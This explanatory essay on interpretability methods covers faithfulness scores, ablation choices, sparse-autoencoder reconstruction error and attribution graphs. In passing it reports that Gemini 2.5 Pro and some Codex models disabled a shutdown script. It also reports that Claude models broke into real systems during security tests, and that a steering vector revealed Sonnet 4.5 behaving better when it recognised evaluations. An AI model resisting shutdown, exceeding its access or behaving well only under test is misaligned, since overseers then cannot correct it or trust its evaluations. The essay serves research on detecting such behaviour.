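Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient, and they can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from people's explanations and see whether the model still performs well. In December 2025, Gao wrote that every existing technique scored exactly zero on the strongest such tests. That leaves plenty of room to measure progress, but it also shows how far the field was from its goal. As evidence of progress, Gao points out that the IOI circuit needed over two dozen whole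 attention heads of 64 channels each, while the sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI trained the sparse models to be interpretable.

One commenter on Gao's post makes a stronger argument for ambitious work. If developers use a partial signal to select or train models, they reward models whose bad behavior doesn't trigger it. A deeper explanation might be harder to evade and would let developers fix the cause instead of suppressing the signal. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it for a frontier model.

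### Confirming a behavior and ruling one out

A researcher can confirm that a model misbehaves by finding one case, but to rule misbehavior out they have to cover every case that matters.

The Sonnet 4.5 result supports the case for partial explanations. The steering vector only partly suppressed evaluation awareness, so the true rate of misbehavior might have been higher than 8%. But even a few real cases were enough to show that the 0% result was misleading, and a complete account of evaluation awareness could not have made that conclusion much stronger. The researchers did need confidence that the cases were real, because the vector might have contained concepts related to misbehavior and so caused the misbehavior it seemed to reveal. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened, but they say researchers should check for it.

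The same method would have been a poor way to show that the model was safe. Several other steering vectors eliminated all verbal signs of evaluation awareness without bringing out blackmail, one of the behaviors the successful vector made more common. Someone who tried only those vectors could easily have concluded that the model behaved well even when it didn't recognize a test.

Anthropic faced the problem of ruling something out when it searched its records for incidents. In July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The three original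 findings remained correct, but they could not rule out others.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is much better evidence that no others occurred, mainly because the search covered more transcripts. Ruling out a behavior inside a network is even harder, because nobody has a list of the ways a model could produce it, whereas a company can count its transcripts.

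An incomplete search can still be useful. Let $p$ be the probability that a hidden behavior exists before the search, and $c$ the probability that the search would find it if it does. Assuming no false alarms, the probability that the behavior exists after a search finds nothing is

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)} .$$

If $p = 0.2$ and $c = 0.9$, this is $0.02/0.82$, or about 2.4%. If $c = 0.5$, it is about 11%. So partial methods can lower the risk considerably if researchers have a good estimate of $c$.

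Estimating $c$ is the difficult part. In the introduction to a July 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin suggests that catching 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help a lot if other techniques fill the gaps. But an average over ordinary concepts may be far too optimistic for a behavior that training has made hard to detect. A complete explanation would avoid this problem because $c$ would equal 1.

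### What steering, diagnosis and assurance require

An engineer can steer a model with any set of features or direction that works. If subtracting a vector reliably stops a behavior without doing much other damage, the engineer doesn't need to know how many other vectors would also have worked. The engineer still has to test the vector under the conditions in which people will use the model, including the system prompt, which made a large difference for Llama 2.

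Diagnosis requires finding the cause of a particular episode. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model was solving math problems in a command-line terminal and had been warned that it would shut down before it could finish them all. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it could not both complete the task and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

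The diagnosis didn't require looking inside the model. The result is good evidence that conflicting instructions caused the resistance to shutdown in this setting, but it doesn't cover every model or every cause. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The method also depends on informative written reasoning. If models put less of their reasoning into words, as Lindsey expects, more diagnoses will require access to activations.

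Assurance, meaning justified confidence that a behavior won't occur, requires knowing every route to the behavior that the relevant inputs could activate. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test may not behave well outside tests. Developers can diagnose the original incident without knowing why the newer models did better, but they need to know why before they can use those results as assurance.

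Current interpretability methods can't provide that assurance. Nanda said in the interview that he didn't see a realistic world in which researchers understand models well enough to give robust guarantees. The difficulty, according to another commenter on Gao's post, is that even a perfect answer to one question about a model requires an argument that no hidden structure anywhere makes the answer wrong. The pragmatists are therefore right that location is too strict a standard for steering and most diagnosis, though it is the right one for assurance. The main disagreement is over whether trying to meet that standard is a good use of researchers' time.

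### What would change each side's mind

Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind say they would welcome a complex method that verifiably works. They would be most persuaded by a detailed circuit analysis that finds a dangerous behavior in a large model after prompting, probes and steering have all missed it. Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that AI agents could test explanations at scale. If so, ambitious work may take much less effort than the DeepMind team assumed, but labeling neurons would still have to lead to the discovery of dangerous behaviors that prompting, probes and steering miss.

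Gao's side should become less confident if scores on the strictest tests stay near zero while partial methods keep catching hidden behaviors, including ones that models were trained to conceal. It would matter even more if those methods kept working on new kinds of models, since Gao's case depends heavily on expecting them to fail there.

A contest could test both positions. Organizers would train some models to produce a behavior through two routes, one of which stays idle until the other fails, and leave other models without the behavior. One team would use probes and steering, and another would try to map the full circuit. Each team would try to remove the behavior and state how confident it was that the behavior was gone. The organizers would then try inputs designed to activate the second route. If the first team's confidence proved accurate over many models, partial explanations might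 be enough even for assurance.

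## What a faithfulness score measures

Leo Gao's defense of full understanding relies on researchers having a way to test whether a circuit is right. The usual test is faithfulness, the share of the full model's task score that a circuit keeps when researchers ablate everything outside it. High faithfulness shows that the circuit can do something like the task under the test conditions. Whether it also shows that the explanation is right depends on what the researchers replaced the rest of the model with and how they averaged the results.

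### One circuit, three scores

Suppose a model has to choose between two names, each correct half of the time, and only two of its parts matter. Part A outputs $a = 1$ when the first name is correct and $a = -1$ when the second is. Part B outputs a number $b$ that has nothing to do with the names. It is 1 on half of the sentences and 3 on the other half. The logit of the first name minus the logit of the second is

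$$a \cdot \min(b,\, 2) .$$

A therefore picks the name, and B sets how strongly the model prefers it. Counted in favor of the correct name, the score is 1 on half of the sentences and 2 on the rest, so the full model averages 1.5. To test the circuit {A}, a researcher ablates B:

| Ablation | Value that replaces $b$ | Average score | Faithfulness of {A} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
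| Resample | 1 or 3, from a random sentence | 1.5 | 1 |

The empty circuit averages 0 in every row because ablating A removes all information about which name is correct. The model and the circuit are the same in every row, but the score ranges from complete failure to better than perfect.

The circuit fails under zero ablation because A's signal can't get through without some output from B. Niels and Iván describe a simpler case, in which a group of parts has the same nonzero output on every input. A circuit that leaves out this group looks very bad under zero ablation and very good under resampling. Mean ablation gives a score above 1 because it sets $b$ to 2, a value that B never produces but that happens to give the full effect every time. Whether B belongs in the circuit depends on whether the behavior to be explained is choosing the right name or choosing it with a certain confidence.

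### How far published scores moved

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the 87% faithfulness score Wang and colleagues reported for their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit depends heavily on how the ablation test is set up. They listed six choices that go into such a test, including the replacement value and whether to ablate whole heads or single connections between them. Of the seven earlier studies they compared, no two made the same six choices.

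Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the score rose substantially. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which also followed the word positions specified in the circuit, had a median score well over 100%. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every position also lowered the score. Some combinations gave scores below 0%. Using more sentences to compute the mean raised the score.

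A replacement value can also carry information. In another of their tests, Pythia 2.8B had to recall whether an athlete played football, basketball or baseball. When the whole model was mean-ablated, it was right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When activations were instead resampled from an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because the new activations were evidence for the wrong sport.

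Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Someone who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all should use zero ablation, and someone who takes it for granted that the model outputs a name should use mean ablation.

The choice of ablation matters even when we know the algorithm a model runs. The tool Tracr compiles a program into a transformer's weights. In one compiled model, a connection carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information but resampling preserves it, so a circuit tested with resampling doesn't need the connection. An earlier benchmark counted the connection as part of the true circuit but graded search algorithms that used resampling, so the algorithms appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the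 true circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

### What later benchmarks changed

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) pairs each test input with a fixed second input that supplies the replacement activations. Everyone therefore runs the same ablation, which makes scores comparable, though a different choice of second inputs would define a somewhat different task.

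They also split faithfulness in two, since researchers had been using one word for two goals. Let $f(C_k)$ be the faithfulness of a method's circuit when it may keep a fraction $k$ of the model's connections. Then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk .$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how closely the circuit matches the model, and 0 is best. If $f$ is 1.5 at half of the circuit sizes and 0.5 at the others, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.5.

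The difference is large in practice. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which describes a follow-up competition, lists both scores for attribution patching with integrated gradients, applied to connections instead of single parts. On IOI in Gemma 2 2B, the method has a CMD of 0.04 and a CPR of 3.20. These scores must come from different families of circuits, because a CMD of 0.04 requires a CPR close to 1. So the same method can select some circuits that match the model closely and others that prefer the right answer about three times as strongly as the model does.

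### Averages that cancel

CMD takes the absolute value at each circuit size but not for each prompt, so errors on different prompts can still cancel. If a circuit scores 1.4 on one prompt and 0.6 on another, its average is 1, even though it is wrong by 40% on both.

In the two-part model, for example, {A} has a faithfulness of 1 under resampling, even though half of the time B receives the value from the other kind of sentence, which doubles or halves the score on the sentence being tested. Faithfulness also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Dividing the average ablated score by the average full score gives $1.5/1.5 = 1$, while averaging the four equally likely ratios gives $(1 + 2 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 1.125$.

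Wang and colleagues scored the IOI circuit by dividing its average logit difference by the full model's. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages for each prompt instead gave substantially higher numbers. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Scores were also consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and the original explanation doesn't account for the difference. Reporting the spread along with the average would take almost no extra work.

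A score above 1 can mean that the researchers ablated parts that normally suppress the behavior, in which case the circuit omits something that shapes it. It can also mean that the test is flawed because the replacement values themselves push the model toward the answer.

### A circuit that outperforms its model

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, November 2026) describes a circuit that illustrates nearly all of these problems, and reports them unusually openly. The paper studies how a model learns a labeling rule from its prompt. The prompt lists up to a dozen sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant ones and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and the model has to label a new sentence.

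In the paper's account of Qwen3-4B, heads in the middle layers store each sentence's class at the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, reader heads attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copier heads turn the result into logits. About two dozen "brake" heads suppress whichever label came last.

Gao and Gao measured the margin by which the log-probability of the right label exceeds that of the wrong one. At the last position, they kept the outputs of a chosen set of heads and replaced every other head's output with its output from a different prompt with the same pair of labels. All earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads the stored information but not how it stores it. The faithfulness columns below subtract the margin with no heads kept, as in the formula Marks and colleagues used.

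| Heads kept at the last position | Margin, rare-word labels | Margin, "foo"/"bar"-type labels | Faithfulness, rare-word | Faithfulness, "foo"/"bar"-type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 1.14 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| 79 named heads | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 189 named heads | 2.40 | 1.44 | 2.33 | 2.29 |
| Random set of about 79 | 0.16 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| Random set of 189 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
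| None | 0.19 | −0.14 | 0 | 0 |

Gao and Gao describe the 79 heads as keeping about 60% of the margin. Without subtracting the empty circuit, the figures are 59% for rare words and 49% for the other labels. With mean ablation instead of resampling, they are 77% and 60%. Reasonable choices of method therefore give scores from 49% to 77%, which readers can't tell from "about 60%" alone.

Less careful choices of replacement activations changed the result. When Gao and Gao replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over ordinary text, an early 67-head version of the circuit did no better than a random set of heads or no heads at all. Those averages were so far from the heads' usual outputs on this task that the later layers stopped working properly. In another early version, the replacement activations came from the next prompt in the dataset, which often contained the same sentences with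 a different pair of invented labels, so the replacements contained the answer in another form. The 79 heads appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49, but after Gao and Gao corrected the mistake, the circuit fell 0.28 short of the intact model.

The random sets preserve almost none of the behavior, so the success of the named heads isn't simply a result of keeping 79 or 189 heads of any kind.

The 189-head circuit more than doubles the intact margin because the heads it leaves out lower the margin on balance. Removing only the leftover heads in the last eight layers raises the margin by 0.65 for rare words and 0.35 for the other labels. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, and it is complete in the sense that the leftover heads there no longer support the answer on balance. But it describes the model's behavior poorly. Its faithfulness is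 about 1.3 away from a perfect match, compared with 1 for the empty circuit and only 0.4 to 0.5 for the 79-head circuit.

The omitted opposition may also affect the model's behavior. When Gao and Gao removed the 24 brakes they had named, the margin nearly tripled, but the model became biased toward whichever label appeared last.

Their best evidence for the explanation is a formula that predicts how much each reader attends to the matching labels. The predictions concern the intact model, so they don't depend on any replacement value. They fitted the formula on prompts with twelve examples, and without refitting, it predicted the attention on prompts with one example per class with a median error of 0.07. It failed on prompts with eighteen examples, where the error was 0.15, so the explanation doesn't hold there.

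### Testing what each part does

A keep-only test checks a researcher's claim about which parts belong to a circuit, but not the claim about what those parts do. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests both. The researcher states what each part of the circuit computes, then replaces that part's activation with its activation on another input for which, according to the explanation, it should compute the same value. Parts outside the circuit can receive activations from any input. If the explanation is right, the output should stay about the same.

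Suppose a researcher claims that one of the IOI heads signals that "John" is the repeated name. Causal scrubbing would replace the head's output with its output from another sentence in which "John" is repeated but the two names come in the opposite order. If the head instead signals where the repeated name first appeared, later heads will avoid the wrong position and the model will choose the wrong name. A keep-only test can't detect this mistake, because the head still runs on the original sentence and its output doesn't depend on the researcher's interpretation.

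The full method also treats each path through the model separately, so a part's output can be replaced differently for each later part that receives it. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes separating them impractical. Most researchers use simpler tests that don't require an explanation of each part.

### Testing a circuit against chance

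In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests. They applied these tests to two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the inputs, within a tolerance of 10 percentage points. A circuit that scores 0.98 on every input fails because the full model always scores higher, even though most researchers would consider 0.98 very good faithfulness. But a circuit that alternates between 1.4 and 0.6 passes, because the test misses large errors that balance out.

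The independence test removes the circuit and compares the scores of the remaining model with those of the full model. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the two sets of scores should be statistically independent across inputs. A faithful circuit can still fail this test if the remaining model tends to score higher on the inputs where the full model scores higher.

The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary connections. A high faithfulness score can't rule them out, since the whole model would score perfectly. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this thousands of times to estimate how much an unnecessary connection typically affects the score. For a circuit to pass, every connection in it had to affect the score more than most of these did.

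Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. None of the four discovered circuits passed the equivalence test. The circuit for induction, which continues a repeated sequence, passed the other two tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI circuit and a circuit for comparing years failed all three. About 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the year-comparison circuit could be removed without much effect on faithfulness.

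These circuits were still far better than chance. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. A high score can therefore show that researchers have found parts of the model that matter for the behavior, even when their circuit omits other such parts and includes some that are unnecessary.

The tests have weaknesses too. Shi and colleagues count a circuit as passing equivalence or independence when the data don't contradict it, so a circuit is more likely to pass when there is less data. They did not measure how often bad circuits pass. The minimality test removes one connection at a time, so it can fail to detect unnecessary parts that cancel each other out. Niels and Iván describe a circuit in which one part does the task, a second always adds 1 and a third always subtracts 1. Removing either of the last two makes the output wrong,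 so each looks essential, but removing both leaves the output unchanged.

### Proving that an explanation works

In 2024, Gross and colleagues proposed compact proofs, which use an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over every possible input, without ablation. They tried this on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list.

With 64 possible numbers and four positions, there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is long and requires no understanding of how the model works. If the model works by attending most to the largest number and copying it, a researcher can check much of this on the 4,096 pairs of numbers and combine the results. This proof is much shorter, but its bound on accuracy is usually looser because it must assume the worst case wherever the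 explanation is only approximate. A better explanation gives a shorter proof of the same bound or a tighter bound from a proof of the same length. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

A proof covers the intact model, so it has to limit how much the parts outside the circuit could hurt accuracy. The 189-head circuit for in-context learning wouldn't help set that limit, since its high score depends on removing heads that oppose the answer. A proof also covers rare inputs that a random sample would probably miss. But it can leave a second route to the answer unexplained if it shows that the route never hurts accuracy.

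The main obstacle is that small, apparently structureless errors add up. The explanation never matches the weights exactly, and the proof has to assume that the mismatches combine in the worst possible way. In a large model, the resulting bound would probably be useless even for a good explanation.

### When the true circuit is known

The most direct way to check faithfulness is to use a model whose circuit the researchers built themselves. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits for *InterpBench*. During training, they swapped activations between inputs, requiring swaps within the circuit to change the output as the intended algorithm would and swaps elsewhere to leave it unchanged. The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary trained models than Tracr's do.

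They evaluated five search methods on 16 of these models. ACDC, which tries removing connections one at a time, and attribution patching with integrated gradients did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. Attribution patching with a single plain gradient did poorly. ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing ($p \approx 0.0004$), although an earlier comparison on circuits found by hand had not clearly separated the two.

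Even in these models, the choice of ablation affects which parts seem to matter. Ablating parts outside the circuit had no effect with resampling or mean ablation, but it did with zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that either zero ablation is unreliable or their circuits are not entirely true.

Mueller and colleagues included a model of this kind, trained on IOI, in their 2025 benchmark. They scored each method's ranking of the model's connections by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

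| Search method | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) | CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
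| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Exact patching matches GPT-2 small best, but it is the worst at ranking the true connections in another model, where it does worse than a random ranking. Attribution patching with mean ablation has nearly the opposite result. So a method's faithfulness on one model is a poor guide to whether it finds the right circuit in another.

This does not show that a faithful circuit can be badly wrong, because the two columns come from different models. Mueller and colleagues also used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. Exact patching did poorly on IOI in Qwen 2.5 too, with a CMD of 0.49. The test in the second column used resampled activations, which put the mean-ablation circuits at a disadvantage.

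Three teams submitted eight methods to the 2025 competition. The best matched or slightly improved on earlier IOI scores for CMD, a measure of faithfulness, with scores as low as 0.01 in some models. But Arad and colleagues list no score on the known circuit for any of the new methods, so the results don't show whether the circuits also became more accurate.

### What would settle the dispute over scores

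Researchers could settle much of this by measuring both faithfulness and correctness in models whose circuits are already known. They would test many candidate circuits, including some padded with unneeded parts, some missing a part that opposes the answer, and some with the right parts but false descriptions of them. For each candidate, they would record its faithfulness under all three ablations, the spread across prompts, and its overlap with the true circuit. If nearly all the candidates that scored close to 1 on most prompts under every ablation also had the right parts, a similarly high score in another model would be good evidence that researchers had found the right parts there too. If padded or incomplete circuits scored just as well, skeptics would be right to treat a high score as only a first check. Detecting false descriptions would require causal scrubbing or a similar test,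 because a score computed by keeping only the circuit's parts can't depend on how those parts are described.

The benchmark models would have to be more realistic than the current ones, which are tiny and perform one algorithm each. Gupta and colleagues regard their benchmark as a minimum standard, since a method that can't find the circuit in such a simple model is unlikely to find one in a large language model. A method's success on the benchmark is much weaker evidence about large models than its failure would be, because large models perform many tasks with the same parts.

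Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary model, so researchers would need to test a proposed circuit by its predictions. They could use it to predict which new prompts the intact model will get wrong, write the predictions down before running the model, and compare them with predictions from a different circuit with the same faithfulness score.

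## What the reconstruction error carries

A circuit of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can make good predictions and still leave out part of the computation. Many tests of such circuits leave in place the reconstruction error $e$, the part of each activation that the features miss. This does little harm if $e$ is only noise, but if it holds part of the behavior, the features give only part of the behavior's location. A circuit of neurons avoids this problem, but much of the evidence about compact behaviors comes from features.

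### How a behavior can end up in the error

An SAE can lose a behavior even when its dictionary contains every direction the behavior uses. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues that training an SAE to use few features favors simple cues. A word that often appears in reasoning needs only one feature, while the variation within the reasoning may need many small ones, and training penalizes each of them.

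Suppose the dictionary's directions are all at right angles to each other, and the SAE chooses the nonnegative activations that minimize

$$\Big\| x - \sum_i a_i d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i .$$

If $x_i$ is the component of $x$ along $d_i$, the best choice is $a_i = \max(x_i - \lambda/2,\, 0)$. With $\lambda = 1$, every component below 0.5 becomes zero. Suppose the cue has one component of 2 and the behavior has 25 components of 0.4 each. Both have the same squared length, since $2^2 = 25 \times 0.4^2 = 4$. But the SAE keeps 1.5 of the cue and none of the behavior, so the whole behavior goes into the error.

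Real SAEs don't solve this problem exactly, and many use a different rule for limiting the number of features. The calculation shows that the reconstruction error can carry a behavior, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Is the error just noise?

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) discusses an early test by Gurnee from the same year. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random vectors at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstructions shifted the model's next-token predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. The errors therefore seemed to affect something the model used.

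Two follow-up studies made the result less alarming. In both, the gap disappeared when each activation was moved along the difference between two other activations instead of in a completely random direction. A random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions is mostly unlike the directions in which activations normally vary, so the model may be fairly insensitive to it. SAE errors still differ from random noise, but they may do about as much damage as other changes of the same size along directions the model uses.

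Engels and colleagues looked for structure in the error itself. They studied 329 SAEs trained on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and for each one they found the matrix $W$ that best predicts the error from the original activation:

$$e = Wx + r .$$

Here $Wx$ is the linearly predictable part and $r$ is the remainder. A feature missing from the dictionary can produce predictable error. If $x = 3d_1 + 2d_2$, with $d_1$ and $d_2$ at right angles, and the dictionary contains only $d_1$, the error is $2d_2$. This is the part of $x$ along $d_2$, so a matrix can compute it exactly.

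Engels and colleagues summarize the predictable share of the error vector as about half, but it ranged from 15% to 72% of the error's variance and was smaller for wider dictionaries. The error's size was much easier to predict than its direction. A linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

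In the middle layers, the remainder of the error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. Choosing the active features more carefully from the same dictionary reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the remainder almost unchanged. A new SAE trained on the remainder had slightly less interpretable features than one trained on the predictable part, and it left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54%. The researchers concluded that the remainder probably contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn.

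Losing either part of the error hurts the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues inserted the reconstruction into Gemma 2 9B, added back one part of the error at a time, and measured how much of the lost prediction quality returned. Each part helped roughly in proportion to its size. This is good evidence that the model uses information in both parts, but the experiment measured average performance on ordinary text. An error could matter for predicting text in general and still contain nothing specific to refusal or verb agreement.

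### Circuits without their error nodes

Feature circuits allow a more specific test, because a researcher can remove their error nodes just like other nodes. In the Pythia-70M study of subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues found that the errors accounted for only 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Yet removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited the performance of even large circuits. Removing the errors from the MLP and attention outputs did less damage.

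Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with their own node-scoring method. Without the MLP and attention errors, their circuits were more faithful than those found with integrated gradients. Some of the damage from removing these errors therefore depends on which features the search keeps.

Errors in the residual stream probably matter more than errors in an MLP's output because the stream contains everything that earlier layers have written, while an MLP's output contains only what one layer adds. When a researcher removes the stream's errors at several layers, the earlier removals also change the activations that later layers start from.

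In the opposite test, Marks and colleagues ablated a few features and left every reconstruction error in place, which ended verb agreement. The behavior therefore depended on those features, although they worked badly without the errors.

The collapse when the errors are removed has two plausible explanations. The errors may carry some of the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, or they may carry nothing about the subject but keep the activations close enough to normal for later layers to work. Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes generally had a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs. This suggests that some of the effect came from features the weaker SAEs hadn't learned.

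Verb agreement may also be an unusually favorable case. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that behavior suppressed through chosen features could still be recovered in models that kept the reconstruction error.

### An exact match by construction

The error is particularly important in attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025 to trace how a model produces one token on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first trained a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then built a replacement model by replacing the MLPs' outputs with the transcoder's.

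Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Small errors at each layer added up, and the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also added back the exact error at every MLP output and froze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt.

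As with an SAE, adding the error back guarantees the match however good the features are. Random features would give the same match, with larger errors. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same kind of graph, notes that the match holds only on the given input because the error terms are specific to that input.

A match on one input also doesn't show that the two models use the same mechanism. Suppose part of a model computes $y = x^2$ and its replacement computes $\hat{y} = x + 1$. At $x = 2$, the true output is 4 and the replacement gives 3, so adding the error of 1 makes them match. If a researcher changes $x$ to 3 and keeps the error fixed, the true output is 9, but the corrected replacement gives $4 + 1 = 5$.

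Ameisen and colleagues ran this kind of test by making the same small changes in both models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew substantially over later layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations with less error but seemed to match the effects of these changes slightly worse.

The graphs are still useful for suggesting which features affect each other. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues use the graphs to form hypotheses, which they then test by intervening on the original model.

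### Nodes that come from nowhere

In an attribution graph, an error node can influence features and the output, but nothing in the graph influences it, so a researcher tracing a behavior backward has to stop there.

Reconstruction error hid almost the entire explanation for one refusal. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled letters and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal features got their input. They suspect the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike ordinary prompts, and safety researchers often care most about unusual prompts like this one.

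Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. To compute them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of every connection and rescale the connections entering each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix of connections, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

The graph replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the words of the prompt rather than at error nodes. The graph completeness score gives partial credit to nodes that receive only some of their input from errors. It is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. This score differs from both kinds of circuit completeness used in ablation tests.

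Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error, and the feature gets 70% from the prompt and 30% from another error. The replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.8, so the score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.7}{1 + 0.8} = 0.76 .$$

| Dictionary, on the same example prompt | Graph completeness | Graph replacement |
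|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores are for a single prompt. The separate transcoders do much worse on replacement even though their completeness is almost the same. A likely reason is that their paths are longer, which gives errors more places to enter. If errors account for 20% of the influence at each step, 64% of the influence is free of error after two steps, but only 41% is after four.

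Pruning leaves out more. A full graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential nodes and connections. Their default settings typically cut the number of nodes tenfold and lose 20% of the behavior explained. The removed nodes count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, the default left 55 nodes and 0.70, and stronger pruning left 27 nodes and 0.58.

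The paper's simplified diagrams leave out still more, including features that the researchers consider necessary but uninteresting. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score these diagrams. A diagram with a dozen labeled boxes therefore shows a selection from a pruned graph that was already incomplete.

Both scores leave out how the model computes its attention patterns, because the graph treats those patterns as fixed. For example, given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. The graph has no error node for this missing step, so it could score perfectly without explaining why the model predicted "Sally".

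### Less variance, better predictions

The share of variance an SAE reconstructs can be a poor guide to how much of a behavior it preserves. Suppose 90% of an activation's variance lies in a direction that later layers ignore, and the other 10% determines the answer. An SAE that captures only the first part reconstructs 90% of the variance but none of the behavior, while one that captures half of the first part and all of the second preserves the whole behavior with only 55% of the variance.

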